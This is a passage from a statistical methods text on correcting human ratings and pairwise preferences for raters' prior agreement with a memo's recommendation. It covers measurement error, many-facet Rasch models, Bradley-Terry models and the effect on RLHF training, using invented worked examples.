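A single *b* means that disagreement lowers a rating by as much as agreement raises it. People may be harsher towards advice they oppose than generous towards advice they like. To allow for this, the evaluator can replace *b* with two slopes, *b*₊ for positive values of *A* and *b*₋ for negative ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) uses a simple version, a regression of people's ratings of news headlines with three categories for headlines that fit the participant's politics, conflict with them or are neutral.

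The running example can't supply two slopes, because it has no neutral raters. The scores show only that *b*₊ + *b*₋ = 4. All of the following fit equally well:

| *b*₊ | *b*₋ | Quality of Memo 1 | Quality of Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Memo 2 beats Memo 1 by a point in every row, so their ranking doesn't depend on which row is used. If a third memo listed the arguments without recommending anything and everyone gave it 7.5, it would beat Memo 2 in the second and third rows but lose to it in the first. A neutral rater's score would settle which is better, but there are no neutral raters, so that score has to be estimated from a straight line between the two groups.

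The evaluator needs people with priors near 50%, since recruiting more supporters and opponents wouldn't help, and should check how many there are before quoting a score for a neutral rater. Neutral raters may also be more or less severe than partisans. In Li and Bakker's data, people at either political extreme rated human notes lower than people in the centre did, and in the headline study moderates gave slightly higher ratings overall than liberals and conservatives. If the panel has no neutral raters, the evaluator would do better to report the gap between memos that take opposite sides, and to show how the other comparisons change across a range of *b*₊ and *b*₋.

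### Errors in the recorded priors

Raters misread questions, click the wrong box or give an answer they wouldn't repeat tomorrow. These errors make *b* too small, which statisticians call *attenuation*. Suppose a large panel has equal numbers of supporters and opponents who score as in the example, but the records put one rater in five on the wrong side. For Memo 1, the recorded supporters average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, and the recorded opponents average 4.8. *b* is half the gap, so it is 1.2 instead of 2.

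If the slope falls to 1.2 in the council's panel while the agreement shares stay the same, the adjusted means are 6.67 − 0.4 = 6.27 and 6.33 + 0.4 = 6.73. Memo 2 still leads, but by less than half the correct margin. With a slope below 0.5, Memo 1 would keep its lead.

When priors are probabilities, the evaluator can describe the errors with the *reliability ratio*:

reliability = variance of true *A* ÷ (variance of true *A* + variance of the error)

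If the errors are random and unrelated to anything else, the estimated slope is the true slope times the reliability. When the true scores have a variance of 0.36 and the errors have a variance of 0.24, the reliability is 0.6, so a true slope of 2 is again estimated as 1.2.

Economists have measured this ratio for facts that people report about themselves. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) gives typical values of 0.9 for years of schooling, 0.8 for earnings and 0.65 to 0.75 for hours worked and hourly wages. A rater's opinion about a proposal they first heard of last week may well be less reliable than any of these.

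Comparing each rater with themselves can make the problem worse. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) checked survey answers against official records and found a reliability of about 94% for earnings in a single year, but less than 59% for the change from one year to the next. Subtracting one year's earnings from the next cancels most of a person's true earnings but not the errors.

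Something similar can happen if raters score one memo about the charge and another about a parking levy. Suppose, as an invented example, that each recorded prior has a reliability of 0.8 and the true priors on the two topics correlate at 0.8. If both memos recommend the policy, the difference in agreement scores between them has a reliability of 0.44. If one memo recommends its policy and the other opposes its own, the reliability is 0.88, because the rater's agreement then differs sharply between the two memos. If the memos take opposite sides of the same proposal, both scores come from a single recorded prior, and the reliability stays at 0.8.

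#### How the errors reach the memos' scores

A slope that is too small also distorts the estimates of quality. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) shows how, using data on 148,019 Dutch pupils. Teachers recommend a type of secondary school for each pupil at about age 12, and pupils from poorer, less educated families get lower recommendations than other pupils with the same test scores. Errors in how the tests measure ability explained 35% to 43% of this gap, which could otherwise be mistaken entirely for teacher bias. If pupils from better-off families have higher ability on average, then of two pupils with the same score, the better-off one is probably a little more able, and a regression counts that difference as an effect of family background.

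In the council's case, more raters agree with Memo 1. Because the priors are noisy, the adjustment removes only part of the agreement effect, and the rest makes Memo 1's estimated quality 0.27 too high. If the panel's average *A* were zero for every memo, this leftover effect would cancel out.

van Huizen and colleagues also show why a tempting repair fails. Some tests report scores that the testers have already pulled towards the average to allow for error, and the bias in the gap between groups is the same with those scores. Suppose the council's evaluator multiplies every agreement score by the reliability of 0.6. The slope goes back up to 2, but the average *A* for Memo 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.2. The adjustment is still 0.4 and the adjusted mean is still 6.27.

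#### Asking twice

A better fix is to ask for the prior twice, in different words and preferably on different days. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation between the answers estimates their reliability. Dividing the slope by this reliability corrects it, so a slope of 1.2 with a reliability of 0.6 becomes 2. The adjusted means then use the corrected slope with the original, unshrunk agreement scores. Averaging the two answers without this correction raises the reliability only to 0.75 and the slope only to 1.5.

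A second answer can also serve as an *instrument*, a variable related to the true prior but not to the error in the first answer. The corrected estimate is how much ratings change with the second answer, divided by how much the first answer changes with the second. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) applied this to an experiment on whether people expect an AI system to make the choices they would make themselves. People's choices in one task are a noisy measure of their preferences, so the paper used their choices in related tasks as instruments. The corrected estimates were larger than the uncorrected ones in every case.

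An evaluator who knows the reliability but has only one answer from each rater can use *simulation extrapolation*. The evaluator adds extra random noise to the priors, measures how far the slope falls, and projects the trend back to zero noise. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, doubling the error variance lowers the slope from 1.2 to 0.86, and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.67. A curve of the right shape through those three points gives a slope of 2 at zero error. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used this method to check a regression on AI judges' scores of interview answers. Some predictors lost statistical significance, but the most important predictor stayed the same.

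Each correction depends on an assumption about the errors. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat its error, so the prior looks more reliable than it is and the correction is too small. If raters really change their minds between the two questions, the prior looks less reliable than it is and the correction is too large.

### Demographics in place of beliefs

Evaluators often know a rater's age, party or education but not their prior beliefs. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted a mixed model to safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people, and found that ratings varied with combinations of race, gender and education. This helps in deciding whom to recruit, but it doesn't show what the raters believed about the subject of a conversation.

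Using a demographic category in place of *A* is like using a badly recorded prior. Even people's own general beliefs matched their specific beliefs only about 67% of the time in the study by Carro, Mester and colleagues. If a category matched at that rate on an evenly split panel, the slope in the running example would fall from 2 to 0.68. Applying that slope to the council's panel would give adjusted means of 6.44 and 6.56, almost a tie. A category such as party may also affect ratings for reasons unrelated to the memo's recommendation, so the error can go in either direction.

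Substitutes for recorded priors are most tempting when some priors are missing. In *Bias in the Loop*, more than half of the people who checked the AI system's figures hadn't taken the survey on attitudes to AI, and the researchers showed them as a separate group. If the council recorded such raters as neutral, the whole effect of agreement would remain in their scores. Dropping their ratings is safer if the people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it.

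### Priors that go with strictness or skill

Fixed severities correct for supporters being more lenient than opponents about everything, but not for raters seeing something in one memo that others miss. Suppose the supporters in the example gave Memo 2 a 5 because they noticed an error in its traffic figures, and would otherwise have given it a 6. The agreement effect would then be 1.75, since the camps would differ by 4 points on Memo 1 and 3 on Memo 2 without the error. The regression still estimates it as 2 because it attributes the point they took off for the error to disagreement.

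If the evaluator has recorded which raters work in transport, they can add a term to the regression that lets those raters score each memo differently from other raters. The regression can separate skill from agreement only if some transport workers oppose the charge and some supporters work in other fields. A later section covers how far to adjust when a prior may be knowledge.

### Two regressions on ratings of AI advice

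Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate 100 texts giving advice for a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and people wrote the other half. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five random texts from 1 to 5, and the statistical model included random effects for raters and texts. Differences between raters accounted for 28.6% of the variance in ratings of overall quality, more than the 19.1% accounted for by differences between texts.

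The AI texts had an average quality rating of 4.02, and the human texts 3.58. People with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings, but adjusting for attitude didn't change the comparison, and the same happened in a second experiment with 500 people. This is unsurprising because participants drew their texts at random, so enthusiasts and sceptics read a similar mix of AI and human texts, as they would on a balanced panel. The attitude score also measured general liking for AI, and nobody recorded whether participants agreed with the advice. Festor and colleagues asked about attitudes after the ratings, so reading the texts may have affected the answers.

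Cheng and colleagues come closer to a regression on agreement, because they randomly assigned participants in their second experiment to a supportive or a critical chatbot. Adjusting for type of conflict, attitude to AI, personality, demographics and experience of AI reduced the supportive chatbot's advantage in quality ratings from 0.46 to 0.375 points, with a standard error of 0.093. Each extra point of positive attitude to AI went with a rating 0.282 higher, so a two-point difference in attitude went with a larger difference in ratings than the chatbot's agreement did. Random assignment should make attitudes similar in both groups, and the adjusted estimate is within the original range of 0.27 to 0.66.

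If the supportive chatbot counts as *A* = +1 and the critical one as *A* = −1, the slope is half of 0.375, or about 0.19 points per unit. But that coding assumes all the participants believed they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a case, and a participant who already felt guilty would have agreed with the critical chatbot. Coding such participants as if they supported their own side has the same effect as misrecording a prior, so the true slope may be steeper than 0.19.

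## Adjusting ratings with many-facet Rasch and other item-response models

Linear regression treats the points on a rating scale as equally spaced, but raters don't use scales that way. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reproduces a rubric for scoring the accuracy of news summaries from 1 to 7. A summary with no false or misleading statement gets a 7. Any detail that isn't in the article, however small, limits the score to 5, and a substantial one lowers it to 4. The difference between no error and a trivial one is therefore two points, while the difference between a trivial error and a serious one is only one.

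Most scales don't specify how far apart their points are, so raters decide for themselves. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give the example of a three-point scale from "needs improvement" through "satisfactory" to "excellent". A rater may feel that the first step is much larger or much smaller than the second. Averaging the scores, or subtracting two points from each, makes sense only if the steps are equal.

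Item-response models estimate the size of each step from the ratings. They come from educational testing, where they explain each answer by hidden quantities such as a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. For ratings, analysts most often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

### From hidden quantities to a rating

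The model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring scores. If *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it, then

ln(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = *q* − *d* − *s* − *t*ₖ

*q* is the quality of the memo and *s* is the severity of the rater, as before. The *criterion difficulty*, *d*, is included because raters may give high marks more freely for "clearly written" than for "uses strong evidence". The *threshold*, *t*ₖ, is the extra difficulty of moving up from *k* − 1 to *k*. Each step has its own threshold, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

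The left-hand side is the log of the odds of the higher score against the lower one. It is measured in *logits*, as are all the quantities on the right, which were previously in points. Adding one logit to the right-hand side multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.72. Only differences between the quantities matter, so software usually sets the average severity and the average difficulty to zero.

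In this invented example, raters score a memo's evidence on a four-point scale from poor to excellent. The memo has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, the rater has a severity of 0, and the thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0.5 − 0 + 1.5 = 2. For a 3 over a 2 they are 0.5, and for a 4 over a 3 they are −1. The corresponding odds are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. Multiplying these in turn, starting from 1, gives the four scores relative weights of 1, 7.39, 12.18 and 4.48. Dividing each weight by the sum gives the probabilities in the first row of this table, and the second row repeats the calculation for a rater who is one logit stricter.

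| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 4% | 29% | 49% | 18% | 2.80 |
| Severity 1 | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% | 2.20 |

Software works backwards from the ratings to find the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that make those ratings most likely.

### Adjusting for severity alone

Analysts mostly use the model to remove differences in raters' severity, which can be large. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, F. Y. Edgeworth found in 1890 that examiners' leniency varied about half as much as candidates' ability. But removing these differences does not help the council.

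Every rater's scores for the two memos add up to 13, whether they are a supporter's 8 and 5 or an opponent's 4 and 9. When all raters score the same memos, a Rasch model estimates each rater's severity from their total alone. The software adjusts the severity until the predicted total matches the actual one. Six equal totals produce six equal severities, so the model has no differences in severity to correct.

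The same rule applies to the memos, so Memo 1, with a total of 40, gets a higher estimated quality than Memo 2, with 38. Recruiting 600 raters in the same proportions wouldn't change this order. When every rater scores every memo, a model with severity as its only rater effect ranks the memos by their total scores. It can reverse that order only when different memos had different raters, for example if the strictest person on the panel scored Memo 2 but not Memo 1.

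Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the model changed a ranking. They analysed 6,312 ratings from a public OpenAI dataset, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 19 systems. Most of the systems were language models trained in different ways, and the others included human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

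Raters who scored the same summary showed poor to moderate agreement. Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. These values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but agreement on a score that nearly everybody uses adds little to kappa.

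In the raw averages, T5 scored highest of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored one of these two models included Rater 10, who was strict and kept to the middle of the scale.

Severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they covered, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, which gives each system's results their own zero point. Comparing systems then requires a further assumption, such as that the raters for each system were equally strict on average. Some of the reordering may come from that assumption. They describe their results as a proof of concept.

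They also tried a single model with a term for the system, but they couldn't estimate its values. A likely cause is that each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system by one logit and lowering all its summaries by one logit would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. The council would have the same trouble with a term for whether a memo supports the charge, because each memo takes only one side. The ratings can't separate the quality of the memos on one side from a bonus that every rater gives to that side, but they can show whether supporters and opponents treat the two sides differently, which is what the council needs to estimate the agreement effect.

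### Adding a term for agreement

The agreement score can enter the formula as a covariate:

ln(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = *q* − *d* − *s* + *gA* − *t*ₖ

The coefficient *g* plays the same role as *δ* in the first section, but it is measured in logits. If *g* is 1, a rater whose prior fully matches the memo has 2.72 times a neutral rater's odds of giving the higher of any two neighbouring scores, and 2.72² ≈ 7.4 times the odds of a rater whose prior fully opposes the memo. A supporter who gives the charge a probability of 0.8 has *A* = 0.6 for Memo 1, so their odds are 1.8 times a neutral rater's.

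The invented approval figures from the section on assigning advice, which are the shares of each camp that gave each version of a memo at least 6, show how to estimate *g*. This outcome has only one step, so the threshold and the criterion difficulty drop out of the comparison. Each percentage converts to a log-odds figure:

| | Version for the charge | Version against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80%, or 1.39 logits | 40%, or −0.41 logits |
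| Opponents | 20%, or −1.39 logits | 70%, or 0.85 logits |

Among supporters, the version for the charge leads by 1.79 logits, which equals the difference in quality plus 2*g*. Among opponents it trails by 2.23 logits, so the difference in quality minus 2*g* is −2.23. Subtracting the second value from the first gives 4*g* = 4.02, so *g* is about 1. The difference in quality is then −0.22 logits, in favour of the version against the charge.

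On a panel with two supporters for every opponent, 60% of raters would approve the version for the charge and 50% the version against it. Under the model, a neutral rater of average severity would approve the first version 50% of the time and the second 55.5%. This calculation assumes that raters in the same camp are equally strict, which a full analysis would not.

An effect that is constant in logits varies in points. The next table uses the invented four-point scale again, with *g* = 1 and a rater of average severity, and adds a second memo that is 3.5 logits better than the first.

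| | Prior opposes the memo | Neutral | Prior matches the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, middling memo | 2.20 | 2.80 | 3.34 |
| Average score, excellent memo | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.97 |

Agreement adds 1.14 points to the predicted rating of the middling memo but only 0.17 to that of the excellent one, because almost everybody already gives the excellent memo a 4. A linear regression would subtract the same number of points from both. The Rasch model also can't produce an adjusted rating of 11 out of 10, as the regression did, because its predictions always stay on the scale. To get an adjusted rating in points, the evaluator sets *A* to zero and severity to its average and reports the predicted score, such as 2.80 here.

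Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, used a model with a covariate of this kind. Analysts call such a model *explanatory* because it includes measured facts that may explain the ratings. Two experts judged whether 249 answers from CodeHelp, a chatbot that helps students find errors in their programs, each met five criteria, such as identifying the student's mistake and giving accurate guidance. The covariate was whether the student had supplied enough information for a useful answer, and the model estimated its effect on each criterion separately.

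The council could copy that last feature by estimating a separate *g* for each criterion, because agreement may raise a score for "persuasive" more than a score for "clearly written". Each *g* would need enough ratings of its own.

Shin and colleagues found that the two experts were almost equally strict, with severities of −0.04 and +0.04 logits. Enough information from the student raised the estimated log-odds of a yes by 0.17 to 0.67 logits, equivalent to 3.5 to 8.3 percentage points, but all five uncertainty intervals included zero. Only about 5% of the students had supplied too little information, which left few to compare the rest with. A council panel with one opponent among 20 raters would make *g* similarly hard to estimate. In Shin and colleagues' tests on held-out ratings, adding the information covariate improved predictions slightly, and adding the topic of the student's question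 made them worse.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent, though. Both experts judged every answer on every criterion, so the rule about totals should nearly hold, and the criterion with the fewest yeses should come out as the hardest. The experts said the chatbot identified the mistake in about 52% of its answers and offered relevant guidance in about 40%. Yet in the fitted model, identifying the mistake is much harder, with a 19% chance of a yes at the model's reference point, compared with 50% for guidance. The covariate is far too weak to explain the reversal. There may be an error in the labels or the fitting, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than for its estimates.

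### Comparing groups of raters

The evaluator can also leave *A* out and let the model estimate a separate correction for each combination of camp and recommendation. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, defines rater bias, also called *differential rater functioning*, as a tendency to rate more harshly or leniently depending on an identifiable feature, such as the type of task or the candidate's group. In the council's case, that feature is the side the memo takes.

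With two camps and two sides there are four corrections, but once the model has estimated the memos' qualities and the raters' severities, any one correction determines the other three. In the approval example, the corrections would be +1 for supporters reading the version for the charge and −1 for supporters reading the other version. For opponents they would be −1 and +1 respectively. This matches the result *g* = 1.

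The methods give different answers when the priors are more detailed. The covariate uses the difference between a rater at 55% and a rater at 95%, but assumes that the effect grows in proportion to *A*. The group method ignores that difference, but it can include undecided raters as a third group and show whether opposition lowers a score more than agreement raises it. It needs more ratings, because each extra group adds corrections to estimate. If the panel is large enough, the evaluator can fit both and check whether the group corrections rise evenly with the prior. Errors in the recorded priors make the estimated effect too small in either version, as in the regression.

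Sachdeva and Boudol used such corrections to check the nine AI models in their study of hateful social media comments. They held the comments' hatefulness scores fixed at values from an earlier analysis of human ratings, then estimated how much stricter or more lenient each model was when a comment attacked a particular group. Of the 126 corrections, covering 14 target groups, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

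This becomes a test for agreement if the recommendation in a memo replaces the group under attack. Once a balanced panel has scored a set of memos, the council can hold the memos' estimated qualities fixed, give the same memos to a new rater, and estimate that person's severity and lean without refitting the whole model. But the fixed scores will still contain any mistakes in the panel's judgment. Sachdeva and Boudol measured how far the AI models departed from the human scale, which may itself contain biases.

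### Raters who differ in other ways

The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, meaning that a difference in quality changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Uto and Ueno (2020), in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, drop this assumption by multiplying the whole right-hand side by a number *a* for each rater:

ln(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = *a*(*q* − *d* − *s* − *t*ₖ)

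Their version also gives each task a multiplier and each rater separate thresholds, so it can describe a rater who rarely uses the ends of the scale. In the first worked example, the average rater had a 49% chance of giving a 3 and a 4% chance of giving a 1. For a rater with *a* = 0.5, those chances are 37% and 11%. This rater's scores are less informative about the memo, so the model gives them less weight.

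Uto and Ueno tested the idea on simulated scores from ten raters, each marking 30 people on five tasks. They made 60% of the raters erratic by replacing half of those raters' scores with random ones. Their model estimated the true abilities with an average error of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for a model that left out rater consistency. They also asked three raters to read real essays in 15 seconds each, expecting inconsistent scores. These raters' estimated consistency was not unusually low, so hurried reading may be harder to detect from the scores than random marking.

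Estimating the extra rater parameters, such as consistency, takes many scores from each rater. In a simulation where each rater gave 90 scores, the typical error in a rater's estimated consistency was about 0.4, whether there were five raters or 30. With 500 scores per rater, it fell to 0.13. Adding raters did improve the estimates of ability.

A consistency term can increase the bias from a lopsided panel if the model has no term for agreement. Suppose the council's panel scores 30 memos, and the two opponents like the memos that the four supporters dislike. The model fits one order of quality to all the scores, most of which come from the supporters. The opponents' scores run against that order, so they get a low *a* and little weight. The estimated qualities then lean further towards the supporters than the plain averages did. Giving less weight to Uto and Ueno's erratic raters was right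 because they were wrong at random, but the opponents are perfectly consistent and start from a different belief.

A rater's severity can also vary along the scale. Jin and Eckes (2026), in *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, fit a model in which each rater can be strict at one step of the scale and lenient at another, and find that such differences affect who passes and who fails. If the council sends forward only memos with an average of at least 6, an opponent may be reluctant to raise a score from 5 to 6. A single *g* would spread that reluctance evenly over the scale.

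*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a model in which a rater's severity towards one subject can depend on the quality of the previous one, and the rater's consistency can rise or fall during the session. The paper applies the model to 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated them for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. On average, the measure of how well raters told odours apart rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to a peak of 1.10 around the eighth or ninth. This suggests that a few practice memos might help the council. The estimated effects of the previous odour on the next rating were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

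Most of the improvement came from modelling individual biases rather than the effects of order. On a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better, a model without individual biases scored 11,166. Letting each rater have their own bias towards each odour, along with some other new terms, lowered the score to 9,660. Adding the effects of order lowered it only to 9,646.

An agreement effect should appear in these individual biases, but a better fit doesn't mean the model has corrected for it. The model assumes that each rater's biases come from a bell curve centred on zero, so they should roughly cancel across raters. On the council's panel, two-thirds of the raters lean towards Memo 1, so their biases don't cancel, and the model would count much of that shared lean as quality. Mignemi and colleagues outline an extension in which facts about a rater predict the centre of the curve, but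 they leave estimating this extended model to future work. In their version, the prediction for a rater is the same for everything they score. The council would need a prediction that changes from memo to memo, which the agreement score could provide.

### Checking the fit

Each model predicts an average score for every rater and memo, and the *residual* is the actual score minus the prediction. When severity is the only rater effect, the running example produces these residuals:

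| | Memo 1 | Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score for every rater | 6.67 | 6.33 |
| Residual for each supporter | +1.33 | −1.33 |
| Residual for each opponent | −2.67 | +2.67 |

The residuals follow the agreement scores exactly. They are positive where the memo matches the rater's prior and negative where it doesn't. An evaluator who has recorded priors can therefore find an agreement effect by plotting the residuals against *A* before adding any new term to the model.

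Without the priors, the same numbers can be misleading. The usual *fit statistic* for a rater is the average of the squared residuals divided by the scatter expected under the model. A value near 1 is normal, and a high value means that the rater's scores don't fit the model. The opponents' residuals are twice as large as the supporters', so their fit statistic is four times as high. They look like the worst raters on the panel only because there are two opponents and four supporters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the raters with the most extreme severity or use of the scale so that managers can retrain them. That is sensible for a rater who gives every memo a 4, but a council that retrained or dropped its worst-fitting raters would lose the opponents and make the panel more lopsided.

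People who work in the Rasch tradition are reluctant to solve such problems by adding terms. According to Winsteps, they take the opposite view from most statisticians, holding that data that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of the quantity the model defines. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise say that analysts should treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, and shouldn't adjust the model to remove it. This approach has an advantage, since a flexible enough model can fit any set of ratings without measuring anything useful. But the council can't rewrite its memos to take no position, and it knows in advance why the ratings will depart from the basic model. An agreement term that the evaluator announces beforehand is easier to defend than one chosen after looking at the residuals.

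Fit checks can also show that a rating scale has too many points. The thresholds should rise along the scale, so that a memo has to be better to get each higher score. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the AI models' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, which means that the models had no clear use for some of the middle answers. They still agreed closely with one another on the question about violence, so high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. The usual fix is to merge neighbouring answers. A score out of 10 is much too fine for the running example, where six raters score two memos and use only four of the available scores. Their ratings contain no information about most of the thresholds, so a four- or five-point scale would suit the item-response model better.

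Niu and colleagues compared these checks with the usual measures of agreement between raters, using people's judgments of AI safety from a public dataset called DICES. The Rasch analysis showed differences in severity, problems with the rating scale and whether the ratings measured a single quality, which the usual measures may not readily show. *Bias and reliability in AI safety assessment* (2025), a related conference paper by Niu and several colleagues, applied the model to 36,400 safety ratings by human moderators. As with policy advice, people may rate safety differently because their values differ. But a moderator's strictness is not a prior about a recommendation, so the council would still need to ask evaluators for their priors. Niu and colleagues also warn that the adjustment for severity can be invalid if the model fits poorly or if different raters score too few of the same memos.

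### When there is more than one kind of quality

All the models in this section assume that each memo has a single underlying quality that every criterion and rater measures imperfectly. Analysts usually test this by checking whether scores on the criteria rise and fall together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that they did, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of 1 across the 19 systems, though four criteria are few for such a test.

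The test is a weak safeguard against political disagreement. Raters may score a memo lower on evidence, clarity and fairness because they oppose its recommendation, or higher on all three because they support it. Eckes describes a similar *halo* effect, in which a general impression affects a rater's scores on separate criteria. The effect makes the criteria correlate more strongly, so the ratings look more like a measure of one quality even though the raters' opinions have affected every score.

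The evaluator should also check whether the raters agree on what makes a memo good. Using the *gA* term means assuming that supporters and opponents would rank the memos in the same order if it weren't for the recommendations. The evaluator can test this by comparing how the two groups rank only the memos that support the charge. With agreement scores of exactly +1 or −1, each rater's agreement is the same for all these memos, so it can't affect how that rater orders them. If supporters prefer the memos about bus speeds and opponents prefer the ones about costs to low-paid drivers, the two groups have different standards, and subtracting an agreement effect won't remove that difference.

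Sachdeva and Boudol made a similar comparison by estimating the comments' hatefulness twice, once from the AI models' ratings and once from the human ones. The two sets of scores ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, even though the AI models spread the most severe questions much further apart. Two camps with a similar result could reasonably share one scale. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation, so the evaluator needs to compare the correlation between the camps with the correlation between two random halves of the same camp.

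If the camps clearly rank the memos differently, the evaluator can report a quality score for each camp or use a model with a second dimension for viewpoint. Mignemi and colleagues list a model with several dimensions among their next steps. A later section covers other researchers' methods for estimating the viewpoint dimension from the ratings themselves. Two scores per memo would be less convenient for the council than one, but they would show councillors that the panel disagrees about what good advice should take into account.

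## Adjusting pairwise preference data

Raters can also read two memos side by side and choose the better one. This removes the effect of severity, because a rater who marks everything down still has to choose one. It doesn't remove the agreement effect, because each rater's prior belief still favours one memo whenever the two recommend opposite things.

In this invented case, 200 people each compare the council's two memos once. Of the 140 who favour the congestion charge, 98 (70%) prefer Memo 1, which recommends it. Of the 60 who oppose the charge, 12 (20%) prefer Memo 1. Memo 1 therefore wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, a raw share of 55%.

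### Why a small tilt matters more in training

An evaluator who sees a share of 55% knows the contest was close. But AI developers also train language models on comparisons, and this training can make a model favor the narrow winner almost every time.

Developers usually train language models on pairwise preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to many prompts. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, this last step multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the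 strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a language model recommends the charge in half of its memos before training, and the reward model gives all memos on the same side the same reward. If Memo 1 wins 55% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20. The trained model then recommends the charge in 55% of its memos with *β* = 1, 73% with *β* = 5, and 88% with *β* = 10. If the panel had contained more opponents and Memo 1 had won only 45% of comparisons, the model would recommend the charge in 12% of its memos with *β* = 10.

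*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar with the length of answers. Ten AI agents each trained a language model, then received the votes of people who had compared their model's answers with those of other models. In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. After three more days of training, the median length of one model's answers grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508. That model's rating also improved more than any other's, even after an adjustment for length. Answers of 61 tokens may have been too short to be useful, so the agent probably didn't add all the extra length just to please voters.

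### A Bradley-Terry model with an agreement term

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns pairwise preferences into a score for each response. With an agreement term, its prediction for the council's memos is

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *q*₁ − *q*₂ + *g*(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

where *P* is the probability that a rater prefers Memo 1, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the memos' qualities in logits. The coefficient *g* works as it did in the Rasch model. The difference *A*₁ − *A*₂ is 2 for a firm supporter of the charge and 1.2 for a rater who gives the charge a probability of 0.8.

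The two camps' choices give two equations:

supporters: ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) + 2*g*

opponents: ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39 = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) − 2*g*

Averaging them gives a quality gap of −0.27, in favour of Memo 2, and subtracting them gives *g* = 0.56. A neutral rater has *A* = 0 for both memos, so their log-odds of preferring Memo 1 are −0.27, which is a probability of 43%. The adjustment reverses the result, as it did for the ratings out of 10. But the 95% range for the neutral rater is about 35% to 52%, which includes 50%, so 200 comparisons are too few to rule out a tie.

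Weighting the two camps equally gives a slightly different answer, (70% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 45%. This is the share Memo 1 would win on a panel with as many supporters as opponents, whereas 43% is the chance that an undecided person would choose it. The two figures differ because equal steps in log-odds aren't equal steps in percentage points. Starting from 43%, a supporter's prior adds 1.12 logits and raises the probability by 27 points, to 70%, while an opponent's prior subtracts 1.12 logits and lowers it by only 23 points, to 20%.

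The difference between the balanced panel and the neutral rater grows as opinions get stronger. If supporters had chosen Memo 1 95% of the time, the balanced panel would choose it 57.5% of the time and the neutral rater 69%. Since this panel has no neutral raters, the 43% estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve between the two camps. A similar model that uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve gives 44%, so the choice of curve matters little here.

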